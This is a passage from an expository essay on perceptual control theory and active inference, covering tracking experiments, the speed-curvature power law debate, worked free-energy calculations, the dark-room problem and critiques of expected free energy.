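Marken compared two models of someone doing a tracking task like Powers's first experiment. A standard regression that predicted the mouse's movements from the cursor's accounted for 5% of their variance, or 12% with the best allowance for delay, while a control model accounted for 99%. The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the control model's simulation included the disturbance, and any system that held the cursor still would have had to move the mouse in nearly the same way. A regression on the disturbance would also have done very well,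 although it could not have explained how people reacted to a disturbance they couldn't see.

Marken's second comparison used a task that looks like plain stimulus and response. People had to move the cursor up to one target when it turned blue and down to another when it turned yellow. Both models accounted for 91% of the variance in their mouse movements. Marken then added a hidden disturbance to the cursor's position. The regression, whose only input was the colour, fell to 47%, while the control model fell only to 87%. People were evidently controlling where the cursor ended up, and they changed their hand movements when getting it there took more or less effort.

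Predicting what a particular person will do on another day is harder. In *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* (2017), Parker, Tyson and colleagues had 20 adults use a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target for 45 one-minute runs each. They fitted a control model to each person's first 15 runs by adjusting its gain, delay, damping and reference value. A week later, with new target movements, each person's own model reproduced their tracking with an average error of 1.82% of the target's range, compared with 1.91% for models fitted to other people.

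The difference was statistically significant but very small. Nearly everything these models capture is common to anyone who tracks well. Gain was the most useful parameter for telling people apart, though nobody knows whether someone with a high gain in this task would have one in other tasks. People also differed in their reference values, which suggests that some were content to hold the cursor slightly above or below the target.

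### Why watching is not enough

In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) tested how well people can identify a goal just by watching. They showed viewers a 32-second video of two people at a whiteboard, each with a pen through one end of a knotted pair of rubber bands. The person on the right moved freely. The person on the left had instructions to keep the knot over a dot on the board, and viewers had to guess what those instructions were.

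None of the 102 people in the first study gave the right answer. In the second, conducted online, 26 of the 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before did (13%). In a third study, the researchers tested the most natural explanation, that viewers were looking at the pens. They told 40 people to watch the knot closely and 39 to watch the left-hand pen. Five of those watching the knot and four of those watching the pen gave the right answer.

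Many viewers thought the person on the left was drawing something, such as "a kangaroo boxing with another kangaroo". Others thought the person was copying the one on the right or doing the opposite. Doing the opposite is a reasonable guess, because keeping the knot still with two equal rubber bands requires mirror-image movements. An experimenter could distinguish mirroring from controlling the knot by replacing the left-hand band with a stiffer one. Someone controlling the knot would then make smaller movements than the other person, while someone mirroring would make equal movements and let the knot drift.

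Willett and colleagues didn't do this, but they built a model whose only goal was to control the knot. Its pen movements correlated at .98 with the person's, and it drew much the same "kangaroos". The model fit best when it kept the knot slightly to one side of the dot. The researchers concluded that the person had been looking at the board from an angle and was lining up the knot and dot as they appeared from there. This explanation is plausible and is what one would expect if people control perceptions, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the fit. They could have tested it by moving the person's head.

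### The dispute over speed and curvature

When people draw a curve, they slow down where it is tighter. *Biological kinematics* (2025), a review, gives the usual formula, in which speed is proportional to curvature raised to the power of −1/3. Where a curve is eight times as tight, the pen moves at half the speed. Researchers have found this power law in walking and in movements of the eyes and tongue, and *The speed–curvature power law in Drosophila larval locomotion* (2016) reports it in crawling fruit-fly larvae. Most of these researchers think it reveals something about how the brain and body produce movement.

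Marken and Shaffer (2018), in *The power law as behavioral illusion*, argue that it does not. They point out that speed and curvature are mathematically related. If *V* is the speed, *R* is the radius of the curve and *D* is a quantity calculated from the velocity and acceleration, then

V = R^(1/3) × D^(1/3).

Most researchers leave *D* out of their analysis. Marken and Shaffer say that this omission is why those researchers find an exponent near one third, and that any departure from one third depends on how *D* and *R* are correlated in the path.

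Their critics reply that the equation is an identity. It holds for every possible movement, so it cannot explain why people make some movements and not others. The critics are right, because *R* is defined as V³/D, and putting that into the equation gives V = V. The equation would still hold if someone traced an ellipse at a constant speed.

*Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm* (2021) describes a robot arm whose reference position moved round an ellipse at constant speed. When the reference moved slowly, the arm kept pace with it and did not follow the power law relating speed to curvature. At the highest speed, a little under one circuit a second, the arm cut the ellipse short, slowed down and sped up, and followed the law with an exponent of about −1/3. The law can therefore arise without being part of the goal, though it isn't mathematically necessary.

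Marken and Shaffer's own experiment provides better evidence. A person used a mouse to move a cursor around an ellipse while a hidden disturbance also moved it. The cursor's speed followed the power law fairly well, with an exponent of 0.3 (positive because they used the radius, which is the inverse of curvature). The mouse's speed did not follow it at all, so the law was not a property of the hand's movements in this task. It could still be a property of the person if their reference value for the cursor changed more slowly at the tight ends of the ellipse. Marken and Shaffer also cite work by Maoz and colleagues, who generated random paths by computer and found exponents that differed from −1/3 by only 0.05 on average. An exponent near that value is therefore weak evidence for any particular biological mechanism.

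Still, the relation between speed and curvature varies in ways that an identity cannot explain. *The relationship between speed and curvature differs in autistic and non-autistic tracing* (2026) reports that the relation differs between the two groups, and that the exponent also depends on the shape, with a steeper relation for spirals than for rounded squares. *Spatiomotor dynamics of hand movements during the drawing of memory-guided trajectories* (2025) reports that when people draw complicated figures from memory without seeing their hand, the relation is steeper than the law predicts on tight curves, and the speed levels off on gentle ones. Marken and Shaffer are right to warn about inferring mechanisms from the law, but their claim that it reveals nothing about how people move is too strong.

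### Goals that last longer than a minute

Tracking tasks are almost ideal for the test. The experimenter suggests the goal, the person can see the controlled variable all the time, and moving one hand always affects it. Few long-range goals meet these conditions. Someone saving for a house might spend half the money on a wedding and take two years to replace it. An experimenter who checked after six months could easily conclude that the person wasn't controlling their savings. It would also be hard to calculate what the savings would have been if the person had not opposed the disturbance, and harder still to stop the person from finding out the balance.

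Marken suggests that experimenters can test for more abstract goals by talking to people. For example, someone who responds to mildly disrespectful remarks with anger or contradiction may be controlling for self-respect. But they may instead be protecting their reputation or correcting a mistake. Nobody can say how far a remark would have lowered their self-respect if they had let it pass, so experimenters can't compare the expected effect with the actual one, as they could in the more precise cursor tests.

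Goals also form a hierarchy. Willett and colleagues note that the person who kept the knot over the dot did so to follow instructions. Pulling on the rubber band would not have revealed this higher goal, but changing the instructions might have.

Tracking tasks also give people little reason to look for new means. Powers's volunteers moved the handle by different amounts, but unlike Romeo, who has to find another way to Juliet, they never had to find another way to move the cursor. The closest they came was learning to skip the faulty part of the handle's range.

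Researchers can identify a controlled variable by disturbing it and checking whether the system cancels the disturbance, but this doesn't show why the system controls it. A system that maximises reward might cancel the disturbance just as well. The same ambiguity arises in tests on AI agents. To tell the theories apart, researchers need a case where the theories predict different actions.

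## Active inference: acting to make predictions come true

Powers explained how people act to control a perception but said less about how the brain forms one. Active inference grew out of theories of perception. In the nineteenth century, the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that people do not see the causes of their sensations directly and have to infer them. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) gives the example of a small object nearby and a large one far away, which can cast the same image on the retina, so the brain needs prior beliefs to tell them apart.

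Friston extended this idea to action. When a sensation doesn't match a prediction, a person can change the prediction or act to change the sensation. *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025) compares acting in this way to using a Ouija board, where people who strongly expect the pointer to move end up moving it themselves.

### The free energy principle and active inference

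Friston and his colleagues usually present active inference together with the free energy principle, which is a separate, mathematical claim about systems that persist. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, illustrate the principle with a fish. A fish cannot live out of water, so being on land is an improbable state for a living fish. In general, a living thing has to stay within a small range of probable states.

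The principle also requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) describes this boundary, called a Markov blanket. In an animal, it consists of the states of the senses and of whatever the animal acts with. If you knew those states completely, knowing the outside world as well would tell you nothing more about the animal's internal states. If such a system also keeps up a steady pattern while energy flows through it, its most likely internal states and its actions change in a way that reduces a quantity called variational free energy, which is not a physical energy. Treating the internal states as *beliefs* about the outside world requires adding an interpretation to the physics, as *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* acknowledges.

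Active inference is the theory that an agent uses its probabilistic model of the world, called a generative model, both to interpret its observations and to choose its actions. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) derives a version of it from standard machine-learning methods without appealing to the free energy principle. One could also accept the principle but doubt that brains perform any such calculations.

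### How free energy bounds surprise

Suppose someone wakes in the night feeling hot. In their generative model, the probability of having a fever is 10%, and the probability of feeling hot is 80% with a fever and 20% without one. The overall probability of feeling hot is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.

The surprise of an observation *o* is −ln p(o), where ln is the natural logarithm. Here it is 1.35, and it would be zero for an observation that was certain to occur. This quantity differs from the feeling of surprise. *The Problems with Prediction* (2017) repeats the philosopher Andy Clark's example of an elephant appearing on stage during a magic show. The audience feels surprised, although strange appearances are quite probable at a magic show.

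With only two hidden states, fever and no fever, the surprise is easy to calculate. An animal would have to add up the probabilities for every possible state of its world, which is not feasible. Variational free energy gets round this problem by using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D[q ‖ p] = Σ q(s) ln(q(s) / p(s))

The sum runs over all the hidden states *s*. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let q(s) be the agent's present belief about the hidden state, and p(s|o) the belief it ought to have after the observation, according to Bayes' rule. Variational free energy is

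F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o).

The last term is the surprise. Since the divergence cannot be negative, free energy is an upper bound on the surprise.

In this form the equation doesn't help the agent, because it contains the very quantities that are too hard to calculate. But the same free energy can also take another form, which *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) sets out:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − (the average of ln p(o|s) under the belief q)

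The first part, called complexity, is how far the belief has moved from the prior, p(s). The second, called accuracy, is how well the belief explains the observation. The agent can calculate both from its belief and its generative model. For the person who feels hot, the results are:

| Belief that they have a fever | Free energy |
|---|---|
| 10% (unchanged) | 1.47 |
| 31% (correct by Bayes' rule) | 1.35 |
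| 50% | 1.43 |

On this theory, perception is the search for the belief with the lowest free energy. At a belief of 31%, the free energy equals the surprise, and no other belief can reduce it. But a different observation can reduce the surprise itself. If the person throws off a blanket and no longer feels hot, it falls to −ln 0.74, or 0.30.

### Body temperature: a worked case

The theory is easier to compare with a thermostat when the hidden state is a quantity such as body temperature. Suppose a person's model predicts 37°C but their senses indicate 35°C, and that both the prediction and the sensory noise follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Precision is the inverse of variance, and determines how much weight a belief or an observation carries. For example, a sensor whose readings have a standard deviation of half a degree has a variance of 0.25 and a precision of 4.

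Let *m* be the temperature the person believes they have, *o* the sensed temperature, *P* the precision of the prior expectation and *S* the precision of the senses. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, show that in the Gaussian case free energy becomes a sum of squared errors weighted by precision. Leaving out terms that stay constant here, it is

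F = ½[P(m − 37)² + S(o − m)²].

The belief that minimises this is an average of the expectation and the reading, weighted by their precisions:

m = (37P + So) / (P + S)

With equal precisions, the belief settles at 36. It settles at 36.8 if the prior is nine times as precise as the senses, and at 35.2 if the senses are nine times as precise as the prior.

So far the person has only formed a belief about being cold. Now suppose they can also warm themselves by shivering. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* (2013) gives the rule that action changes in whichever direction reduces free energy, and changes faster where free energy falls more steeply. Shivering affects free energy only by changing the reading. If each unit of shivering adds a degree to the reading, shivering should therefore increase at the rate S(m − o).

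As the reading rises, the belief rises too, but it stays ahead. With equal precisions, the belief is 36 when the reading is 35, and 36.5 when the reading is 36. The reading catches up only at 37. If the belief adjusts much faster than the shivering does, putting the formula for *m* into the rule gives

rate of change of action = [PS / (P + S)] × (37 − o),

which is zero only when the reading is 37. This holds even if the senses outweigh the prior by nine to one. The belief then starts at 35.2, which is still higher than the reading, so the person keeps warming up.

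Once the reading reaches 37, the person is adding two degrees by shivering. If a window then opens and a constant draught takes away one degree, the reading drops to 36, and the shivering increases until it adds three degrees and the reading returns to 37. The error is then zero, but the shivering continues at its new level because, as in Kennaway's heater, the error determines only how fast the output changes. Unlike in Powers's simpler loop, where some error always remained, an error persists here only if the disturbance keeps changing. If the draught took away another tenth of a degree every minute, and both precisions were 1 with time measured in minutes, the reading would settle at 36.8.

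The calculation assumes that shivering has no upper limit, that the body's response to cold warms it, and that the sensor is accurate. If the sensor read two degrees too low, the same process would heat the body to 39°C.

### Expectations that resist evidence

The expectation of 37°C works as a prior preference, a goal written as a probability distribution over the observations an agent expects to obtain. With an accurate sensor, expecting a temperature of 37°C is the same as expecting a reading of 37°C. Buckley and colleagues state that such expectations encode an organism's desires. An expectation can serve as a goal only if contrary evidence does little to change it. If the person got used to being cold and came to expect 36°C, they would stop warming up at 36°C.

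Evolution can't have fixed the expected position of an arm, as it might have fixed the expected body temperature. To raise an arm, on this theory, a person has to predict the sensations of a raised arm while sensing that it is still hanging down. Those sensations are good evidence against the prediction, and if the brain revised the prediction to match them, the arm would stay where it was. Friston and colleagues propose that the brain temporarily lowers the precision of sensations from the limb, so that the prediction persists until the muscles have made it true. This is called sensory attenuation.

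People sense their limbs less vividly and less reliably while moving them, as Vance (2017) notes in *Action Prevents Error*. But a rival theory, that the brain issues motor commands, can explain this too. The brain could keep copies of the commands and use them to discount the sensations the commands are about to cause.

Lowering sensory precision can also slow action. In the temperature example, *S* determines both how much the senses affect the belief and how fast the person acts, so if *S* fell to zero, the person would never shiver. A moving person therefore needs sensation to have little influence on the belief that the arm is rising, but enough influence on the muscles to raise it. This is possible in Adams and colleagues' account because the brain's signals to the spinal cord set the gain of the reflexes there as well as their targets.

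### Predictions in place of motor commands

Adams and colleagues argue that the brain produces movement by sending out only predictions of the sensations the movement will cause. Someone who reaches for a cup predicts what the reach will look and feel like, including the changing lengths of the arm muscles. The predicted lengths go down to the spinal cord, where motor neurons compare them with signals from stretch sensors in the muscles. Any mismatch makes the muscles contract until the signals match the prediction. On the conventional view, the brain instead works out which commands to send to the muscles and uses a copy of them to predict the resulting sensations.

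The knee-jerk reflex uses the same circuit. When a doctor taps the tendon, the muscle stretches and its sensors signal a length the brain did not predict, so the muscle contracts. In a voluntary movement, the prediction changes first. The predictions do the same job as the reference values Powers thought the brain sends to its muscle loops.

*Embodied skillful performance* (2021) objects that this only appears to solve the hardest part of the problem. Many combinations of muscle activity can bring a hand to the same place, and something still has to translate the intended position into one of those combinations.

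Adams and colleagues looked to anatomy for evidence that the motor cortex sends predictions rather than commands. In the visual system, the connections that carry signals up from the eyes tend to drive their targets strongly and end in compact clusters, while those running back down spread more widely and mostly modulate activity already under way. The motor cortex's outgoing connections should resemble the downward visual ones if they carry predictions, and the upward ones if they carry commands. Adams and colleagues compared six kinds of feature in published studies, and all but one, the layer of cortex where the connections begin, fitted the prediction account. The match is impressive, but the researchers were interpreting anatomy that others had already described, and a modulating connection could carry a reference value just as well as a prediction.

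They also cite experiments in which half a second of electrical stimulation to a monkey's motor cortex moved its arm to a particular place, wherever the arm started. This would be expected if the stimulation specified a destination rather than a fixed set of muscle commands. Critics reply that such unnatural stimulation may reveal little about how the cortex normally works.

Some of the clinical evidence concerns precision. Parr and colleagues note that damage to the pathways from the motor cortex to the spinal cord, such as from a stroke, leaves people with exaggerated reflexes. This makes sense if those pathways normally turn down the reflexes' gain. Reflexes are similarly exaggerated in stiff person syndrome, in which the immune system attacks an enzyme that makes an inhibitory chemical messenger. These cases are good evidence that the nervous system adjusts reflex gain, but not that the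 gain represents confidence in a prediction.

People who have lost the sense of where their limbs are pose the most serious difficulty. Adams and colleagues explain that these patients can still move because a prediction activates the motor neurons even when no incoming signal cancels it. But Vance points out that the whole prediction would then count as error, so the muscles should receive a very different signal from normal and the movement should go wrong.

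Accurate movement often depends on sensory feedback, but not always. Vance describes a man who had no useful feedback from his hands and yet could perform many practised hand movements quickly and accurately. He could still drive his old car, though he could not learn to drive a new one. Another patient, reaching with his eyes closed, made much larger errors than healthy people at slow and natural speeds but was as accurate as they were when he moved fast.

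Defenders of active inference could say that these patients' brains had learned to send different predictions. Vance replies that there is no sign of a period of relearning, and that a brain capable of such a change should have coped with the new car. Vance proposes instead that the brain sends commands through a separate channel and also predicts their sensory effects, so that action prevents prediction errors instead of correcting them. This fits the fast movements better, since they leave anyone little time to use feedback. The results are also hard for Powers's theory to explain, because it too relies on feedback from the muscles. Still, they come from only a few patients, and the patients' trouble with slower movements shows how much people normally depend on feedback.

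### The dark-room problem

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection that if agents act to minimise surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there. The paper is written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that how surprising a sensation is depends on the agent's model. The sensations in a dark room are nearly constant, but they are still improbable for an agent whose model predicts a rich and stimulating environment. Similarly, someone who turns up for a football match and finds the ground empty is surprised because there is so little to look at. Animals that have evolved to live in caves would find a dark room unsurprising.

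Sun and Firestone (2020) point out in *The Dark Room Problem* that a person lying in the dark could predict their growing hunger perfectly well, so hunger alone need not drive them out of the room. The hunger is surprising only if the person also has a fixed expectation of being well fed. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) suggests that natural selection supplies expectations of this kind, such as an aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar.

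These expectations cannot just summarize what usually happens. *The Problems with Prediction* quotes the critics Gershman and Daw, who ask whether someone who has been poor all their life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because being rich would be so unusual. To explain why people accept the money, the theory has to assume they hold an expectation that their experience contradicts.

What an agent does to minimise surprise depends on which expectations it has. Thornton imagines several camera robots at a football ground, each of which sees a pink blob. One has a model in which blobs are common, so it does nothing. Another expects every surface to have a texture, and wanders around until it finds a tartan flag. A third recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. All of them are minimising surprise, so we can't predict what any of them will do from that principle alone. Friston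 answers that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the model that best suits its environment. This explains where a model might come from, but we still need to know which model a robot has before we can predict what it will do.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) defend the theory by saying that agents make optimistic predictions, such as expecting adequate blood sugar even during a famine. They see no essential difference between goals and predictions. In their view, precision determines whether a mismatch leads someone to act or to change their mind. A hunger striker, for example, temporarily gives a social or political expectation more precision than the expectation of being fed. A child who expects to be brilliant at maths may revise that expectation after finding that she isn't.

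Sun and Firestone argue in their reply, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), that a prediction is optimistic only if it matches what the person wants. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation, while someone else's would be a feast. They also point out that people make many predictions they hope will be wrong. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash to the bar. If predictions worked like goals, that expectation should make the person drink more. Likewise, people who expect a stock-market crash do not usually try to cause one.

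The argument from pessimism shows that a goal is not just a forecast. A person lost in the snow can forecast a body temperature of 35°C while doing everything possible to keep it at 37°C. Representing this requires two probability distributions, one for what the agent thinks will happen and another for what it acts to bring about. Some work within the theory makes much the same distinction. According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018), the state that minimizes free energy depends on whether the agent has preferences. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) defends the reply to the dark-room problem but rejects this use of the word "optimism", because an agent could just as well expect to sit in the dark and would then seek out dark rooms.

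The reply therefore solves the dark-room problem by reintroducing goals under another name. The theory does extend the ordinary idea of a goal with a common scale, called precision, for weighing goals against evidence and each other. But it explains the most basic goals much as Powers did, as something organisms inherit.

Sun and Firestone also imagine a more comfortable room, with a drip that supplies the right fluids and a thermostat that keeps the temperature ideal. All of a person's bodily expectations would come true there, yet most people would still want to leave. Curiosity might explain why. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied to Sun and Firestone's first article in *Curious Inferences*, arguing that an agent that plans ahead has a reason to leave a dark room and explore, because what it learns will help it avoid surprises later. Sun and Firestone object that people also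 replay favourite songs and reread familiar poems, from which they have little left to learn.

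## Expected free energy: choosing plans under uncertainty

Someone who shivers until they reach 37°C is responding to the temperature they sense now. Choosing between lighting a fire and looking for a blanket is harder, because they have to compare observations they haven't made yet. Active inference compares plans using a score called expected free energy. A plan scores lower when its likely observations are closer to the preferred ones and when the agent expects to learn more from it. The agent favours the plan with the lowest score.

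### The four parts of the model

Suppose a hungry animal can open one of two boxes. Box X contains food half the time, at random. Box Y either always contains food or never does, and the animal thinks these are equally likely. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, build models of such choices from four parts:

- The likelihood is the probability of each observation in each hidden state. At X, the probability of finding food is 0.5. At Y it is 1 if Y is the full kind of box and 0 if it is the empty kind.
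- The transitions are the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and the action. Here, opening a box takes the animal to that box and doesn't change which kind of box Y is.
- The preferences are a probability distribution over observations: 0.8 for food and 0.2 for no food.
- The initial beliefs are the probabilities the animal gives to the hidden states before it acts, here 0.5 for each kind of Y.

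*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) explains that an agent generally has to learn the likelihood and the transitions from what it observes. Its preferences are goals rather than forecasts, so they need not match its experience.

### Two forms of the same score

Let P(o) be the preferences and P(o|s) the likelihood. Let Q(o) and Q(s) be the observations and hidden states the agent predicts if it follows a plan, and Q(s|o) what it would believe after making an observation. The entropy of a distribution, H, measures its uncertainty. It is zero if the result is certain and ln 2, or 0.69, for a fair coin. The first form of expected free energy is

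G = D[Q(o) ‖ P(o)] + (the average of H[P(o|s)]).

The first term, risk, is the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. The second, ambiguity, is how uncertain the observation would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. Switching on a light in a dark room reduces ambiguity, for example, because things then look different from each other. The second form is

G = −(the average of ln P(o)) − (the average of D[Q(s|o) ‖ Q(s)]).

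The first average is larger when the agent expects observations it prefers. The second is the expected information gain, which is how much the observation is likely to change the agent's beliefs.

To see that the two forms agree, write out the divergence in the first one. Risk is −H[Q(o)] minus the average of ln P(o), so adding the ambiguity gives

G = −(the average of ln P(o)) − (H[Q(o)] − the average of H[P(o|s)]).

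The last bracket is how much the agent's uncertainty about the observation would fall if it knew the hidden state. Information theory shows that this always equals the expected information gain, which is the average fall in the agent's uncertainty about the hidden state after it makes the observation.

Some papers define preferences over hidden states instead of observations. Risk then includes an extra term that cannot be negative, so the first form can be higher than the second.

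### Giving up food for information

The table scores the two boxes, along with a more generous version of X that pays 80% of the time. The figures are rounded.

| Box | Risk | Ambiguity | Average of −ln P(o) | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, food 50% of the time | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| X, food 80% of the time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.22 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

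The penalty is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, for finding food and −ln 0.2, or 1.61, for finding none. The original X and Y are equally likely to provide food, so both have an average penalty of 0.92. But opening Y reveals which kind of box it is, an information gain of 0.69, while opening X teaches the animal nothing because it already knows the odds. If it didn't know them, opening X would also provide some information, about the model's likelihood rather than a hidden state. Friston and colleagues call this kind of information gain novelty.

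The animal still chooses Y when X yields food 80% of the time, giving up a good chance of food. Even if X always yielded food, it would only tie with Y, at 0.22. This is strange if the animal will never open another box, since it cannot use what it learns. Friston and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that expected free energy makes an agent seek information beyond what its task requires.

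The stronger the animal's preference for food, the less food it will give up. If its preferred probability of food were 0.99 instead of 0.8, the generous X would score 0.93 and Y 1.61, so the animal would choose X.

The probability of choosing a plan is usually proportional to e^(−G), where G is the plan's score. For the original boxes, this makes the animal twice as likely to choose Y as X. All the scores can also be multiplied by a precision, and a higher precision makes the choice less random. With a precision of 10, the odds in favour of Y are about 1,000 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

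### New means, same preferences

Suppose the animal opens Y, finds food and keeps going back. It has nothing more to learn there, but it now expects food every time, so Y still scores 0.22, compared with 0.92 for the original X. Then an experimenter secretly swaps Y for an empty box.

The next time the animal opens Y, it finds nothing and concludes that Y is now the empty kind. When it rescores its plans, Y is certain to provide no food and no new information, so Y's score rises to 1.61 and the animal turns to X. Its preferences are still 0.8 and 0.2, but its beliefs have changed, and so has the best way to get food.

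The animal can do this only if its model allows some small chance of a swap. Otherwise an empty Y would be impossible under the model, and Bayes' rule would give no new belief. The animal also needs a usable alternative among its plans. Rescoring lets it choose between means already in its model, whereas the reorganisation in Powers's theory is supposed to create new ones.

A perturbation can also change the goal itself. Most models keep the preferences fixed. *Deriving time-averaged active inference from control principles* (Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the fixed reference values of bodily regulation, and uses control theory to derive a version of active inference in which higher levels of the model set the preferences of lower levels as circumstances change. This is very close to Powers's hierarchy of reference values.

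### Planning over future beliefs

If the animal can open a box twice, the sensible strategy is to open Y, look inside and then decide what to do next. Scoring every fixed sequence, such as "Y, then X", would miss this strategy, because each sequence specifies the second action before the animal knows what is in Y.

Friston and colleagues proposed sophisticated inference, in which the agent considers how its beliefs will change as it plans. For each action, it imagines the observations that might follow, works out what it would believe after each one, and scores its next possible actions given those beliefs. The first action's score is its expected free energy plus the average score of the actions that would follow.

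Suppose the animal opens Y first and always takes the better option afterwards. Half the time it finds food and returns to Y, which scores 0.22. The other half it finds Y empty and turns to X, which scores 0.92. The average is 0.57, so the total for opening Y first is 0.79. The best fixed sequences score 1.14, provided that the animal doesn't count the same information twice. An agent that scores fixed sequences can still change its mind after looking in Y if it rescores its plans at each step, but it will have undervalued that first look.

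The number of possible futures grows very quickly. With 5 actions and 64 states, there are about 10 billion paths of four moves. Friston and colleagues' program drops any branch whose probability falls below 1/16, which leaves a few hundred to evaluate. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) extends the search to cooperation by alternating between one agent's possible actions and the other's.

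Friston and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze. One upper arm held a reward and the other a shock, and a cue in the bottom arm indicated which was which with 95% accuracy. A rat that looked two moves ahead visited the cue until it had learned that the reward was always in the left arm, then went straight there. A rat that looked only one move ahead behaved similarly. But when the researchers made the cue slightly unpleasant, the rat that looked one move ahead stayed at the start and learned nothing, while the rat that looked two moves ahead still went to the cue.

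The two rats also differed in how far ahead they looked, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of sophistication. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) provides a better test. An agent had to reach the correct one of two goals, or it could settle for a safe option worth a third as much. A cue would show which goal was correct, but the agent then moved to a random place, so its next move had to depend on where it landed. An agent that scored fixed plans visited the cue in 66% of 200 runs and reached the correct goal in 61%. An agent using sophisticated inference visited the cue in every run and reached the correct goal in 94%.

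Another of Friston and colleagues' simulations resembles James's contrast between Romeo and the iron filings. A rat wanted to reach the centre of an eight-by-eight grid in which some squares gave mild shocks. If it looked fewer than four moves ahead, it got stuck behind the barrier of shocks nearest to the centre. If it looked four moves ahead, it took the shortest safe route, even where this led away from the centre. The rat already knew where the shocks were, so it found the detour by looking far enough ahead, not through curiosity. A longer barrier could still have trapped it.

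Curiosity mattered once the rat no longer knew about the shocks or preferred the centre. It visited nearly every square in 64 moves, because it had less to learn from squares it had already visited. Without the information term, the rat made one move, returned to its starting square and stayed there. This is a small version of the dark room problem, which the desire to learn is enough to prevent here.

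### Does curiosity follow from minimising free energy?

Supporters of active inference have argued that this curiosity follows from the theory. They say that an agent that minimises free energy must expect to choose plans that will minimise it in future, or it would not be that kind of agent. If expected free energy is just variational free energy applied to the future, modellers don't have to add a desire for information as a separate assumption.

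Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute the last step. They extend variational free energy to the future by keeping its form and averaging over the observations a plan might bring. They call the result the free energy of the future. If P(o, s) is the generative model with the preferences built in, the two quantities are:

free energy of the future = the average of [ln Q(s|o) − ln P(o, s)]

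expected free energy = the average of [ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

The free energy of the future contains the agent's belief after the observation, while expected free energy contains its belief beforehand. Expected free energy therefore equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain, so on this account the agent's curiosity comes from how expected free energy is defined.

They also point out that variational free energy is useful because it is an upper bound on surprise, so an agent that lowers it also limits its surprise. If the agent's inferences are accurate, expected free energy is a *lower* bound on the surprise the agent can expect, measured against its preferences, so lowering it doesn't necessarily limit that surprise. For instance, the original boxes both have an expected surprise of 0.92, but Y's expected free energy is only 0.22.

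Millidge and colleagues propose an alternative called the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires. It has the same information term as expected free energy, and they suggest it could replace expected free energy in many agents. The next table applies all three scores to the boxes.

| Score (lower is better) | X, food 50% of the time | X, food 80% of the time | Y |
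|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Expected free energy | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |

When X gives a reward 80% of the time, the animal goes to Y only if it chooses by expected free energy. Switching to the proposed replacement definition can therefore change what an agent does.

Millidge and colleagues also claim that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because information gain appears as a penalty when they split that quantity into accuracy and complexity. This isn't true in the box example. Because the preferences there concern only observations, greater accuracy exactly offsets the penalty, and the agent is indifferent between Y and the original X. But an indifferent agent isn't curious, so their main argument still holds.

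Friston and colleagues give two other derivations in *Sophisticated Inference*. One assumes that agents already favour plans that lead to unambiguous observations, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The other considers systems that settle into a steady state that doesn't depend on where they started. For these systems, a plan's score is its risk plus β times its ambiguity, where β depends on the system. Expected free energy is the case where β is 1. If β is 0, only risk remains, and the original X and Y tie. A steady state is therefore not enough to produce this kind of curiosity, and the derivation needs a further reason for β to be 1.

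### Recent attempts to rebuild the theory

Kenny also finds that expected free energy is not the expected value of a variational free energy. According to Kenny, the field generally treats the formula as a definition because its two parts are easy to interpret. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) includes expected free energy in the agent's prior beliefs about which paths the agent will take, and defends the formula as a combination of Bayesian decision theory and the theory of optimal experiments. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) treats it as a utility that depends on the agent's beliefs. On that view, an agent can value being well informed as it values food, and the formula doesn't need to be derived from free energy.

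Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries try to restore the link with variational free energy. They add "epistemic priors" to the generative model. These priors make a plan more probable if it could lead to many different states, and a state more probable if it gives clear observations. A further prior favours observations from which the agent can learn about its model. They prove that minimising ordinary variational free energy in this enlarged model minimises average expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs.

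In their own T-maze, the agent with these priors always visited the cue and found the reward. Versions without the priors always skipped the cue and found the reward about half the time. The proof shows that one procedure can handle both perception and planning, but it doesn't answer Millidge and colleagues' objection, because the curiosity now comes from the added priors. These priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs the agent is trying to work out.

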